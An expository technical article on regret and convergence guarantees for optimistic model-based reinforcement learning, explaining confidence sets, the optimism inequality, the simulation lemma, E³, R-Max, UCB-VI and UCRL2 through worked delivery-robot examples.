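# Regret and convergence guarantees for optimistic model-based reinforcement learning

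## What are a learned model, regret and optimism?

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, observes the results and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of a numerical reward. A model-based program also learns a model of how the environment's states change and what rewards they give, and uses it to plan. The model is unreliable where data are scarce, so a plan that does well in the model may fail in the real environment. Optimism in the face of uncertainty is one way to deal with this. An optimistic learner keeps every model that its data do not rule out and plans as if the most favourable one were true. It then tries the plan in the real environment and uses the new data to narrow the set of models.

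In 2002, Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh, with their algorithm E³, and Ronen Brafman and Moshe Tennenholtz, with R-Max, proved that a learner of this kind reaches near-optimal behaviour in a time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* (Jaksch, Ortner and Auer, 2010) instead limits how much reward the algorithm UCRL2 loses while it is still learning. A theorem that limits this loss is called a regret bound.

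### A robot and two corridors

A Markov decision process (MDP) is an environment in which the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action. For example, suppose a delivery robot starts every trip at a junction. The long corridor always gets it to the mail room late, for a reward of ½. The short corridor gets it there on time, for a reward of 1, unless a door halfway along is locked, in which case the reward is 0. The door is locked on a random quarter of trips. This MDP has six states (the junction, the two corridors, and the three ways a trip can end) and two actions, left and right, which matter only at the junction.

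One trip is an episode, a run of H steps after which the environment resets. H is the horizon, which is 3 here because the robot picks a corridor, drives through it and hands over the parcel. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, and its value is the expected total reward of an episode in which the robot follows it. Taking the long corridor has value ½. Taking the short one has value ¾ × 1 + ¼ × 0 = ¾, so the best policy takes the short corridor, even though it fails on one trip in four. The payoffs come from a two-choice example in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (Foster and Rakhlin, 2023).

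Anyone who knew all the probabilities could find the best policy by calculation alone, using dynamic programming. This method computes the value of each state at the last step, uses those values to pick the best action at the step before, and continues back to the start. In reinforcement learning, the learner does not know the probabilities and can find them out only by making trips.

### Fitting a model from counts

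When states and actions are few, the simplest model is a table of frequencies. Let N(s, a) be the number of times the learner has taken action a in state s, and N(s, a, s′) the number of those times after which it landed in state s′. The estimated probability of the transition is

P̂(s′ | s, a) = N(s, a, s′) / N(s, a).

If the robot has entered the short corridor 40 times and found the door open 28 times, its model gives a 0.7 chance of getting through. For larger problems, practitioners replace the table with a neural network and usually fit it by maximum likelihood, choosing the parameters that make the observed transitions most probable.

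The estimate of 0.7 involves two kinds of uncertainty. One is noise, which is a property of the environment. The door is locked on some days and open on others, and no amount of data will let the robot predict which. The other is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of data and goes away with more. A count of 28 out of 40 is compatible with a true share of 0.75, and also with 0.6.

The interval shrinks slowly, halving only when the number of trials quadruples. Foster and Rakhlin use an interval of ±√(2 ln(2K²A/δ) / n) around the observed average, where n is the number of trials of the action, K the number of episodes, A the number of actions and δ the accepted probability of error. With two corridors, 10,000 episodes and δ = 0.05, the interval is ±0.34 after 400 trials and ±0.17 after 1,600. The intervals are this wide because they must all contain the true averages at once, for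 every action and every episode.

Such intervals around all the entries of the table define a confidence set, which contains the models consistent with the data so far at the chosen confidence level. For each pair of state and action, Jaksch and colleagues limit how far a candidate model's transition probabilities may be from the counted frequencies and how far its mean reward may be from the observed average. They choose these limits so that the true MDP belongs to the set with high probability.

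### Regret

Regret is the reward lost, summed over time, compared with always following the best policy. Write V⋆ for the value of the best policy and Vₖ for the value of the policy that the learner follows in episode k. After K episodes,

Regret(K) = (V⋆ − V₁) + (V⋆ − V₂) + … + (V⋆ − V_K).

The formula compares expected rewards, so a robot that picks the short corridor and meets a locked door has no regret for that trip. A robot that takes the long corridor has a regret of ¼, even though it delivers its parcel. Regret also counts the expected reward the learner gives up to gather information, which makes it a stricter measure than the quality of the final policy.

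Jaksch and colleagues study an environment that never resets. They define regret as the best long-run average reward per step, multiplied by the total number of steps T, minus the rewards the learner collected. The learner is compared with the best policy along the path that policy would take. Some earlier work judged the learner only from the states it had reached, and Jaksch and colleagues object that a learner could then have zero regret without ever reaching the rewarding states.

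How fast regret grows with K matters more than its size at any one moment. For example, one robot might always take the long corridor, while a second has a total regret of 0.25 × K^(2/3) over K episodes and a third has 0.25 × √K.

| Episodes K | First robot: total (per episode) | Second robot: total (per episode) | Third robot: total (per episode) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 25 (0.25) | 5.4 (0.054) | 2.5 (0.025) |
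| 10,000 | 2,500 (0.25) | 116 (0.012) | 25 (0.0025) |
| 1,000,000 | 250,000 (0.25) | 2,500 (0.0025) | 250 (0.00025) |

The regret of the second and third robots is sublinear, meaning it grows more slowly than K, so regret divided by K tends to zero and the average value of their policies tends to V⋆. Up to logarithms, their regret grows at the rates Foster and Rakhlin prove for two standard algorithms on problems with a single choice per episode. These rates are K^(2/3) for a learner that mixes in random actions at a fixed rate and √K for an optimistic learner.

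Total regret still rises without end in both cases. At a million episodes the third robot has made 1,000 trips through the wrong corridor, and the average does not reveal when it made them. (PAC bounds count poor episodes directly.)

### What "with probability 1 − δ" and Õ hide

For UCRL2, Jaksch and colleagues prove that with probability at least 1 − δ the regret after T steps is at most

34 · D · S · √(A · T · log(T/δ)),

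where S is the number of states and D, the diameter, measures how long it takes to get from one state to another. The probability refers to the luck of the run. With δ = 0.05, up to one run in twenty may break the limit, and for such a run the theorem offers no smaller limit of any kind. Lowering δ is cheap, because it appears only inside the logarithm. Jaksch and colleagues use this to bound the expected regret: they set δ to 1/(3T), and the unlucky runs then add no more than 1 to the average.

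The abstract gives the same result as Õ(DS√(AT)), where the O drops constant factors, here the 34, and the tilde drops logarithms. For a million steps and δ = 0.05, the dropped factor is about 139, and with a δ a hundred times smaller it is about 157. Since each reward lies between 0 and 1, regret can never exceed T. The dropped factor keeps the full bound above that trivial limit for roughly the first 15,000 steps, even before multiplying by D, S and √A. An Õ bound is therefore useful for seeing how regret grows and which features make a problem hard, but it is a poor forecast of the regret in a particular application.

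### How planning on one fitted model goes wrong

Fitting a model as well as possible and then following the plan that scores highest on it goes wrong in two opposite ways.

The plan with the highest estimated value tends to be one whose value the model overestimates. Suppose a building has ten corridors, each independently open on half of all trips, and a robot gets a reward of 1 if the corridor it chooses is open and 0 otherwise. After the robot has tried each corridor twice, its estimates are unbiased, but there is about a 94% chance that at least one corridor was open both times. A planner that takes the maximum will then choose such a corridor, expecting a reward of 1 but getting ½ on average, because taking the maximum favors estimates that are too high by chance. With long plans and many actions, there are far more than ten candidates.

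*Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Arumugam, Abel and colleagues, 2018) calls this planner overfitting, though a more common name is model exploitation. *Learning Dynamics Models for Model Predictive Agents* (2021) gives an example in which the task is to swing a ball on a string into a cup. On the learned model, the planner often tried to pass the ball through the bottom of the cup, so the reward it expected differed from the reward it obtained. The study concludes that a good fit to the data is not the main indicator of how well planning will go.

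Tests on held-out data can miss the problem because they sample situations other than those the planner selects. *Goodhart in the Planner* (2026) reports that a reward model for a drawer-opening robot had an accuracy of 0.88 on held-out data, but its scores for the planner's proposals had a correlation of only 0.07 with the true reward. That result is for learned rewards, not learned dynamics, but the selection effect is the same.

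*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines two models as exploitable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. For finite MDPs with discounting (a reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γᵗ, with γ below 1), the paper proves that any two models are exploitable on the set of all stationary policies, unless they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. The theorem establishes only that a reversed pair exists, not that a planner will choose the wrong policy because of it or that the reversal greatly reduces the return.

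The paper therefore also bounds the size of the reversals. If no transition distribution is off by more than δ′ in total variation (the largest difference between the probabilities that the two models assign to the same event) and rewards lie between 0 and 1, a reversal can be no larger than about 100δ′ at γ = 0.9 and 10,000δ′ at γ = 0.99. Small errors therefore matter more when the learner plans further ahead. An error of 1% allows a reversal of about 1 out of a maximum value of 10 at γ = 0.9, but about 100 out of 100 at γ = 0.99, where the bound guarantees nothing.

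The opposite mistake, an estimate that is too low, may never be corrected. Suppose the robot tries each corridor once and then always follows the best-fit model. With probability ¼, the door is locked on its one trial of the short corridor, and the model estimates that corridor's value as 0. The long corridor scores ½, so the robot takes it on every later trip. It never collects more data on the short corridor, so the estimate stays at 0. This is the first robot in the table. Foster and Rakhlin use this example to show that the greedy strategy can have linear regret: averaged over all runs, the loss is at least about K/16.

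When the model overrates a plan, the robot tries it, and the disappointing result is added to the data. Roboticists rely on this correction. *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning; Lessons We've Learned* (2021) recommends collecting more real data and retraining the model whenever a planner exploits its errors. The robot doesn't try plans that the model underrates, so those errors aren't corrected this way.

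Occasional random actions would solve the robot's problem at the junction, but they scale badly with the number of steps. Foster and Rakhlin describe an MDP that works like a combination lock. At each of H steps, one of two actions leads onward and the other removes any chance of reward, which comes only after the last step. With 20 steps, random choices reach the reward about once in a million episodes.

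### Greedy, sampled and optimistic choice

Suppose a robot knows the long corridor well and has tried the short one once, when the door was locked. A greedy learner follows the best policy for the best-fit model, so it stays with the long corridor. Posterior sampling draws one model at random from the Bayesian posterior, the distribution that weighs each model by its prior plausibility and its agreement with the data, and follows the best policy for that model until the episode ends. If the robot initially considered every frequency of open doors equally likely, then after one locked door the short corridor is still better in a quarter of the models drawn, and the robot will soon try it again. An optimistic learner chooses the policy with the highest value under any model in the confidence set. After one trial that set still contains models in which the door is almost always open, so the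 robot returns immediately to the short corridor. It keeps doing so as long as the upper end of its interval lies above ½, as it always does while the interval contains the true value of ¾. The optimistic robot also overrates plans, but deliberately and only as far as its data allow, and *Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) notes that the effect of the optimism fades as the learner resolves its uncertainty.

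## Which model errors does optimistic planning correct, and which does it leave?

A learner corrects only the model errors it encounters while following its plans. If the confidence set contains the true environment, these are the only errors that cause an optimistic learner to lose reward. Other errors stay in the model without reducing reward, but they matter when someone uses the model for another purpose. If the set is too narrow and excludes the true environment, the learner can keep losing reward forever without seeing anything that contradicts its model.

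### The optimism inequality

In episode k, an optimistic learner picks the highest-valued pair of a policy and a model from its confidence set. Call the policy πₖ and its value in the chosen model Ṽₖ, the optimistic value. Vₖ is still the value of πₖ in the real environment. If the true environment is in the set, then the best policy paired with the true environment is one of the candidates, and the value of that pair is V⋆. The learner took the highest value available, so

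Ṽₖ ≥ V⋆.

Subtracting Vₖ from both sides limits the regret of the episode:

V⋆ − Vₖ ≤ Ṽₖ − Vₖ.

The left side depends on the best policy, which the learner does not know and may never have tried. The right side depends only on πₖ, the policy the learner is about to follow. It is the difference between the reward the learner expects from πₖ and the reward πₖ yields on average. If an optimistic learner has high regret in an episode, it must therefore have expected much more reward than πₖ yields on average, and the results of such episodes are evidence against the model it chose.

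A greedy learner has no such guarantee. Let V̂(π) be the value of a policy π in its fitted model. Since πₖ scores at least as high there as the best policy π⋆,

V⋆ − Vₖ ≤ (V⋆ − V̂(π⋆)) + (V̂(πₖ) − Vₖ).

The last bracket is the amount by which the model overestimates the value of the plan the learner follows, and data from that plan reduce it. The bracket before it is the amount by which the model underestimates the value of the best policy, and following πₖ may produce no data about that. For the robot that met a locked door on its only trial of the short corridor, the underestimate is ¾ and the overestimate is 0. Optimism ensures that the learner never underestimates the best policy, which leaves only errors that its own trips can correct.

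### Adding up one-step errors

The gap Ṽₖ − Vₖ concerns a whole episode, while the learner's counts concern single transitions. The simulation lemma connects the two. Its name goes back to Kearns and Singh (2002), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, who used a version of it for E³. In a form given by Foster and Rakhlin, and with known rewards to keep the formula short, it reads

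Ṽₖ − Vₖ = Σₕ E[ Σₛ′ (P̃(s′ | sₕ, aₕ) − P(s′ | sₕ, aₕ)) · Ṽₕ₊₁(s′) ].

P̃ and P are the transition probabilities of the optimistic model and the real environment, respectively. Ṽₕ₊₁(s′) is the reward that the optimistic model predicts from state s′ to the end of the episode. E is the expectation over real episodes in which the learner follows πₖ.

For example, suppose a corridor has two doors in a row, and the robot gets a reward of 1 if it passes both. Each door is open on 80% of trips, independently of the other, but in the optimistic model each is open on 90%. The model predicts a value of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, while the real value is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, so the gap is 0.17. At the first door, the model overestimates the chance of getting through by 0.1 and predicts a value of 0.9 for a robot that does, so this error contributes 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 to the gap. At the second door, the model overestimates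 the chance by 0.1 again and the reward for getting through is 1, but the robot reaches that door on only 80% of trips, so this error contributes the other 0.8 × 0.1 × 1 = 0.08.

The proof replaces the optimistic model with the real environment one step at a time. It considers an episode in which the first h steps follow the real environment and the rest follow the model. The value of this episode is Ṽₖ when h = 0 and Vₖ when h = H. Increasing h by one switches a single step from the model to the real environment, in a state the learner reached by real steps, and so adds one term to the sum.

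The lemma also holds with the model and reality swapped, but the sum then runs over the states the learner would visit if the model were right, which it may never reach. The version above is the useful one for learning because it weights each error by how often the learner encounters it, and the learner collects data in those same states. The errors also only add up over the H steps. Foster and Rakhlin warn against taking this for granted, since without optimism small errors in the estimated values can make the resulting policy exponentially worse.

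The original lemma is stricter because Kearns and Singh wanted every policy's return to be nearly right in the model. With S states, a planning span of L steps and returns of at most 1, they require every transition probability to be correct to within about (ε/(SL))² to make returns accurate to within ε. Brafman and Tennenholtz (2002) reduce this to ε/(SL) in *R-max*. With 10 states, 20 steps and ε = 0.1, the requirement falls from about 0.00000025 to 0.0005. Both requirements apply to every transition probability, including those a good policy never uses.

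### How the errors shrink and why they sum to √K

UCB-VI, the algorithm from *Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, keeps the model fitted from counts and adds a bonus to the reward of each state-action pair, instead of searching a confidence set. The bonus is larger where data are scarcer. Howson, Pike-Burke and Filippi (2023) note in *Optimism and Delays in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* that earlier work had shown that every model-based optimistic algorithm has an equivalent form with bonuses.

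In the analysis by Foster and Rakhlin, the total reward of an episode lies between 0 and 1, and the bonus after n visits is

2√(ln(2SAHK/δ) / n).

The bonus is large enough to cover the error in the next state's predicted value under the optimal policy. With 10 states, 4 actions, 5 steps, 10,000 episodes and δ = 0.05, the bonus drops below 1, the largest possible reward, after 73 visits to the same state and action at the same step.

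The proof also has to limit a larger error. The learner computes its optimistic values from the same data as its transition estimates, so the two sets of errors may line up. Foster and Rakhlin guard against this by bounding the error for every possible assignment of values to the S next states at once, which gives

8√(S ln(2SAHK/δ) / n).

In the same example, this takes about 11,600 visits to fall below 1. The factor √S does not come from anything the robot experiences, and a more careful argument removes it from the leading term of the regret bound.

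What remains is to add up 1/√n over all visits. A pair of state and action visited 100 times contributes 1/√1 + 1/√2 + … + 1/√100 = 18.6, and one visited 10,000 times contributes 198.5. In general n visits contribute at most 2√n, so a hundred times as many visits cost only about ten times as much. At each of the H steps, the K episodes distribute exactly K visits over SA pairs. The total is largest when the visits are spread evenly, which gives

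SA · 2√(K/(SA)) = 2√(SAK)

for one step and 2H√(SAK) for all of them. This is the pigeonhole sum. A learner cannot keep arriving at places where it has little data, because there are only SAH such places and every arrival adds to the data.

Multiplying by the larger of the two error limits gives a regret of order HS√(AK), up to logarithms. The simulation lemma concerns average errors, while the counts record where the robot happened to go, and allowing for this difference adds a term of order √(HK). In the example with 10 states, HS√(AK) equals 10,000 after 10,000 episodes, which is no better than the trivial limit, since no episode can lose more than 1. After a million episodes it is 100,000, a tenth of the trivial limit. (The constants and logarithms would raise both figures.)

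Every step after the optimism inequality depends on the learner receiving the results of an episode. Howson and colleagues study delayed results, such as when a patient returns to the clinic only weeks after a treatment. In the meantime, the learner may repeat a bad plan because it has not yet seen how the plan performed. They prove that regret grows by an extra term proportional to the average delay and to HSA, among other factors. Up to logarithms, this term does not grow with the number of episodes, so delays postpone the correction but do not prevent it.

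### E³ and R-Max

The first proofs of this kind divided the data more crudely. E³ (Explicit Explore or Exploit) counts a state as known once the learner has tried every action there a fixed number of times. In any other state, the learner takes the action it has tried least often there. Its model contains only the known states and one artificial state that represents all the others.

In a known state, E³ computes two plans. The first maximises reward within the known states. The second ignores the real rewards and maximises the chance of reaching the artificial state, which means leaving the known states. The learner follows the first plan if it is good enough and the second otherwise.

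Kearns and Singh prove that at least one of the two plans is always worth following. Suppose no plan confined to known states comes within α of the best possible expected return. Then at least α of the best policy's expected return must come from runs that leave the known states. If no run can return more than G, the policy must leave them with probability at least α/G. With α = 0.1 and G = 1, some plan therefore reaches an unknown state at least one time in ten. Each of the S states becomes known after a fixed number of visits, so the exploration has to end.

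Brafman and Tennenholtz's R-Max replaces the two plans with one. In its model, any action that the learner has tried too few times earns the maximum reward at every step from then on. The learner always follows the best plan for this model. The plan's predicted value is at least the best real value, because the model only adds reward. The predicted value differs from the plan's real value only on runs that include an insufficiently tried action, and on each such run by at most the maximum reward. So if the plan falls short of the best by more than α, it has a probability of at least α divided by the maximum reward of trying such an action. This argument combines the optimism inequality and the simulation lemma, with an error that is either zero or as large as possible.

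Brafman and Tennenholtz wanted a method that also works in games, where an opponent influences which states come up. A learner in a game cannot decide to explore, because the opponent may steer it back to familiar states. R-Max does not have to make that decision, because if the opponent keeps it in familiar states, it collects nearly the reward it expected. Bonuses for untried actions were already common in reinforcement learning, and a standard textbook described optimistic starting values as a "simple trick". Brafman and Tennenholtz contributed a proof that optimism works and did not claim to have invented it.

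The weakness of both algorithms is the fixed threshold. R-Max ignores its data on an action until the number of trials reaches the threshold, then treats the estimate as exact. With 10 states, a planning span of 20 steps, rewards up to 1 and ε = 0.1, the formula gives a threshold of about 5 × 10¹¹ trials of each action in each state. The proof shows that this number is polynomial, but it is too large to be practical. Jaksch and colleagues calculate that guarantees of this type translate into regret that grows at best like T^(2/3). Confidence intervals that narrow with every visit, as in UCRL2, also use the early data and achieve regret that grows like √T.

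### An overrated corridor and an underrated one

The optimism inequality assumes that the true model is in the confidence set. Suppose a robot knows that one corridor gives an average reward of 0.5 per trip. A second corridor is unexplored and gives a reward of 1 or 0 on each trip. The robot uses Hoeffding intervals, which extend √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)) to each side of the observed average after n trips. With δ = 0.01, any one interval contains the true average with probability at least 99%.

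Suppose first that the unexplored corridor has a true average reward of 0.2. With no data, its interval runs from 0 to 1, so the robot goes there. If the observed average matches the true one, the upper end of the interval falls below 0.5 after 30 trips and the robot stops going there. The observed average may be higher by chance, but as long as the interval contains the true average, its upper end is at most 0.2 plus twice the half-width, which drops below 0.5 at trip 118. With a probability of at least 99%, the robot therefore loses no more than 118 × 0.3, or about 35 units of reward, however many episodes follow.

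A smaller difference causes a larger total loss because it takes longer to detect. If the corridor gave a reward of 0.47, the robot might need about 11,800 trips and lose about 350. Over 10,000 episodes, the loss is largest, at about 325, when the difference is about 0.033, which the robot has just enough trips to detect. This worst-case loss grows in proportion to √K, which agrees with the pigeonhole sum.

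Now suppose the unexplored corridor's true reward is 0.9, but the robot's interval for it is 0.3 ± 0.1. The interval's upper end is 0.4, so the robot takes the known corridor and gets the 0.5 it predicted. Ṽₖ − Vₖ is therefore 0, but the regret is 0.4 in every episode, or 4,000 after 10,000 episodes. A monitor that compares predicted with obtained reward would not detect the error, because the two match.

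Bad luck alone is very unlikely to produce such an interval. A half-width of 0.1 at δ = 0.01 requires 265 trips, and a corridor with a mean reward of 0.9 would almost never average 0.3 over that many. More plausibly, the robot made ten trips while builders were blocking the corridor and got through on three, and an engineer shrank the theoretical intervals because they seemed too wide. The proper interval after ten trips is 0.3 ± 0.51. Its upper end of 0.81 is still below 0.9, but it is high enough that the robot would have tried the corridor again, and the new trips would have corrected the estimate. An interval can also be too narrow because no model in the class fits the environment, or because the members of an ensemble agree too closely.

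| True pay of the unexplored corridor | Robot's interval | What the robot does | Reward lost | Do its trips correct the error? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 to 1 | Tries it, gives up by trip 118 | About 35 in total at most | Yes, as far as needed |
| 0.9 | 0.6 ± 0.1 | Takes it | None | Yes |
| 0.9 | 0.3 ± 0.1 | Never takes it | 0.4 per episode | No |
| 0.4 | 0.1 ± 0.1 | Never takes it | None | No |

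In the last three rows the interval does not contain the true value, but this reduces the reward in only one of them. Intervals need to be wide enough not to rule out the best policy, and an error elsewhere in the table may do no harm. Foster and Rakhlin observe that their proof uses optimism only for the value at the start of the episode, although the usual way to ensure this is to be optimistic at every step. Howson and colleagues impose a stricter condition that is easier to work with. They require that, with high probability, the bonus is at least as large as the estimation error for every state, action and time.

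Some algorithms need no confidence intervals because they keep trying plans that look bad. Foster and Rakhlin describe one that assigns each candidate policy a probability that falls as its estimated shortfall grows. With an exploration parameter of 100 and an estimated shortfall of 0.2, a robot with two corridors would take the worse-looking one about once in 21 trips. If its estimate of 0.3 for that corridor comes from three successes in ten trips, about six more trips would raise the average above 0.5, which would correct the error within roughly 125 episodes. The guarantee is weaker, since for finite MDPs the regret bound exceeds the one for UCB-VI by a factor of about H√(SA), which is 32 in the example with 10 states, 4 actions and 5 steps.

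### Errors that cost no regret

The corridor with a reward of 0.2 also shows that an optimistic learner may know little about the plans it has rejected. When the robot gives up on this corridor after 30 trips, its interval for the reward runs from 0 to just under 0.5, so it has established that the corridor is worse than the known one, but not that the reward is 0.2. After 10,000 episodes, the interval is ±0.016 for the known corridor and still ±0.30 for the rejected one.

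A learner with low regret collects little data about bad plans, because it rarely follows them. Each trip through a corridor that is worse by 0.3 adds 0.3 to the regret, so a learner whose total regret is 35 has made at most 116 such trips. Kearns and Singh present it as an advantage of E³ that the algorithm need not build a complete model of the environment if it can get a high return without one.

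The missing data matter if the reward changes. Suppose parcels sent through the rejected corridor become worth three times as much. The corridor's true value rises to 0.6, making it the better choice, and its confidence interval now runs from 0 to almost 1.5. A learner that kept its confidence set and can still make trips would try the corridor again and find out whether it is better. Someone who had only the fitted model, with its single estimate for each corridor, could not tell whether to switch.

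Checking a different policy raises the same problem. Suppose an engineer wants to use the learned model to check whether a cleaning robot that must use the rejected corridor will get through on at least a quarter of its trips. It will not, but the data are compatible with any rate from 0 to almost 0.5. Simulating ten million trips in the fitted model would give a very precise estimate of the model's success rate, not the real one. The engineer could instead evaluate the policy under the least favourable model in the confidence set. This gives a valid lower bound on the policy's value if the set contains the true model, but here the bound is 0.

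A good regret bound does not ensure that the learned model can evaluate a new policy. The simulation lemma weights the model's errors by how often the new policy visits each state, but the regret proof bounds only the errors weighted by the learner's own visits. A new policy is therefore easy to evaluate if it stays where the learner has been, but may be impossible to evaluate if it goes elsewhere.

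### Exploring without a reward

Anyone who plans to reuse a model can collect its data through reward-free exploration from the start. In this setting, the learner first explores without seeing any reward, then has to find good policies for whatever rewards it is given, using only the data it has collected. Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues introduced the setting in *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (2020), noting that practitioners often adjust a reward function by trial and error until the behaviour is right, and that learning from scratch for each version wastes data. *Adaptive Reward-Free Exploration* (2020) makes the same observation.

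An optimistic learner maximises the reward plus a bonus for uncertainty, so it explores only where the reward might be high enough to justify it. The exploration phase in *On Reward-Free Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2020) instead uses a reward made from the uncertainty alone. Such a learner would keep returning to the corridor with reward 0.2 because it is still uncertain about it. The second plan in E³, which gets reward only for reaching unfamiliar states, is an early example of this.

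The algorithm of Jin and colleagues first learns how to reach each state at each step of the episode. It sets an artificial reward of 1 for being in that state at that step and runs an existing learning algorithm, which yields policies that reach the state about as often as possible. It then draws these policies at random, has them try all actions in their target states, and records the transitions. Apart from states that are very hard to reach, no policy visits a state-action pair more than 2SAH times as often as the pair appears in the resulting data. By the simulation lemma, a model that is accurate enough on such data gives nearly correct values for every policy, so the engineer could also use it to check the cleaning robot.

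Coverage requires extra episodes. For a single known reward, finding a policy within ε of the best takes on the order of SAH²/ε² episodes. Jin and colleagues prove that reward-free exploration needs at least on the order of S²AH²/ε², which is S times as many. With 10 states, 4 actions, 5 steps and ε = 0.1, ignoring constants and logarithms, this is 1,000,000 episodes compared with 100,000. Intuitively, planning for a fixed reward requires only the average value of the next state, one number for each state and action, while planning for an arbitrary future reward may require the whole distribution over S next states.

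*Reward-Free RL is No Harder Than Reward-Aware RL* (2022) finds that the extra factor does not appear in linear MDPs, where transitions and rewards depend linearly on a fixed list of features. R-Max also covers the whole environment when run without a reward, but Jin and colleagues calculate that it needs far more episodes than their method.

Exploring first and collecting reward later also gives worse regret than optimism when the reward is known and fixed. An exploration phase that finds a policy within ε of optimal takes a number of episodes proportional to 1/ε², and the learner may lose reward in all of them. Afterwards it loses up to ε per episode. With the best choice of ε, total regret over K episodes grows like K^(2/3), compared with √K for an optimistic learner.

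Even reward-free exploration leaves some errors in the model. Jin and colleagues ignore a state at a given step if no policy can reach it at that step with probability at least ε/(2SH²), because with rewards between 0 and 1 per step, such states barely affect the value of any policy. In the example, this threshold is 0.0002, so the model may be wrong about a state at a given step if every policy reaches it at that step in fewer than 1 in 5,000 episodes on average.

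## What does UCRL2 guarantee when states and actions are few?

Jaksch and colleagues prove that when the numbers of states and actions are finite, UCRL2's regret grows no faster than √T, up to logarithmic factors, provided the learner can get from every state to every other. But with the published constants, the bound is uninformative until the learner has taken billions of steps, even with ten states. Later algorithms achieve the lowest possible growth rate, up to logarithmic factors, and the newest ones need far less data before that rate applies.

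### One phase of UCRL2

UCRL2 runs in an environment that never resets. Its only inputs are the states, the actions and the accepted error probability δ. It divides time into phases and follows a single policy within each one. Its predecessor UCRL, from 2007, did the same, but its guarantee required that every policy eventually reach every state.

At the start of a phase, UCRL2 updates its model and its confidence set from the counts. After t steps in total and N trials of action a in state s, a candidate model's mean reward may differ from the observed average by at most

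√(7 log(2SAt/δ) / (2N)),

and its transition probabilities p̃ must satisfy

Σₛ′ |p̃(s′) − P̂(s′ | s, a)| ≤ √(14 S log(2At/δ) / N).

The sum on the left is the L1 distance, which is twice the total variation distance and never exceeds 2. Suppose S = A = 10, δ = 0.05, and the learner has spread a million steps evenly over the 100 state-action pairs. The limit is then 0.09 for rewards and 0.53 for transitions, so a candidate model can move up to 0.26 of the probability from one next state to another, relative to the estimate. The limits contain log t so that the set keeps containing the true MDP as t grows. The probability that the set excludes the true MDP at step t is at most δ/(15t⁶).

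Next, extended value iteration searches this set for the policy and model with the highest average reward per step. Ordinary value iteration starts with a value of 0 for every state and repeatedly computes, for each state, the best available sum of immediate reward and average value of the next state. It stops when all the values grow by nearly the same amount per round, because that amount is the average reward per step. The extended version makes the choice of model part of the action. In each state, the planner picks an action together with any reward and any transition probabilities that the limits allow:

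uᵢ₊₁(s) = maxₐ { r̃(s, a) + maxₚ Σₛ′ p(s′) · uᵢ(s′) }.

Here r̃(s, a) is the highest allowed reward, and p ranges over the allowed transition probabilities. This turns the confidence set into one larger MDP, which takes little more computation to solve than an ordinary one.

The inner maximum is simple to compute. Suppose an action has led to three rooms with frequencies of 50%, 30% and 20%, their current values are 10, 6 and 0, and the L1 limit is 0.4. The planner adds half the limit, 0.2, to the probability of the best room and takes it from the worst, so the probabilities become 70%, 30% and 0%. The average value of the next state rises from 6.8 to 8.8. The planner stops when its policy is within 1/√t of the best average reward that any model in the set allows.

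UCRL2 then follows this policy until the learner has visited some state-action pair as often during the phase as in all the time before it, or once if the pair was untried. This limits the number of phases to SA·log₂(8T/(SA)), or about 1,630 in a million steps with 100 pairs. Without resets, frequent policy changes could add a lot of regret, because the learner may be in a bad state for the new policy. In the proof, each change adds at most D to the regret.

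### The diameter

The diameter D is the expected number of steps needed to get from any state to any other by the fastest policy, at worst:

D = max over s ≠ s′ of ( min over policies π of E[steps from s to s′ under π] ).

Suppose a delivery robot works in a row of ten rooms, with ten actions in each, and its best action for moving to the next room succeeds 45% of the time. Getting from one end to the other requires 9 successful moves, which take 9/0.45 = 20 attempts on average, so the diameter D is 20. If every attempt succeeded, D would be 9. Jaksch and colleagues show that D is always at least log_A S − 3, but it has no upper limit. If the robot can enter a state that it can never leave, D is infinite and the theorem does not apply.

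The regret depends on D because a learner that tries a bad action may end up in a bad part of the environment and need up to D steps to get back. D also limits how much the planner's values can differ between states. If one state's value exceeded another's by more than D, the planner could do better from the worse state by first travelling to the better one, losing at most D steps of reward. The journey cannot take longer in the optimistic model, because the planner can always choose the true transition probabilities.

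### Where the bound comes from

For each visit to a state-action pair, the optimistic and true transition probabilities may each differ from the observed frequencies by the full L1 limit d, in opposite directions. Since state values differ by at most D, this error can increase regret by as much as d·D per visit. The limit d contains a factor √(S/N), and by the pigeonhole argument, the sum of 1/√N over all visits is at most a constant times √(SAT). Together these give D · √S · √(SAT) = DS√(AT). Transition errors alone contribute about 9 times this, multiplied by the square root of a logarithm. Reward errors, phase changes, random variation and some simplification raise the constant to 34, which gives Theorem 2, the bound of 34 · D · S · √(A · T · log(T/δ)) from the first section. With probability at least 1 − δ, the bound holds simultaneously for every T above 1.

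Corollary 3 turns this into a waiting time. With the same probability, the average regret per step is at most ε for any

T ≥ 4 · 34² · (D²S²A/ε²) · log(34DSA/(δε)).

For the robot in the ten rooms, with S = A = 10, D = 20 and δ = 0.05, the bound in Theorem 2 stays above the trivial limit T, and so gives no information, until about 1.2 × 10¹⁰ steps. At one action per second, this takes about 380 years. Corollary 3 guarantees an average loss of at most 0.1 per step only after about 3.0 × 10¹² steps. (Solving Theorem 2 directly gives about 1.4 × 10¹², because the corollary trades some precision for a closed formula.)

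These worst-case constants don't predict how long the robot will take to learn. The proof assumes that model errors always point in the most harmful direction, that each error adds as much regret as the diameter allows, and that visits are spread across states and actions in the way that makes total regret largest.

### The lower bound

Jaksch and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can do much better in every environment. Take any algorithm, at least 10 states and 10 actions, a diameter D of at least 20·log_A S and at least DSA steps. Then there is an MDP of that size and diameter in which the algorithm's expected regret is at least

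0.015 · √(DSAT).

The reason is the same as for the corridors in the previous section, where the difference that caused the most regret was one the robot had just enough trips to detect.

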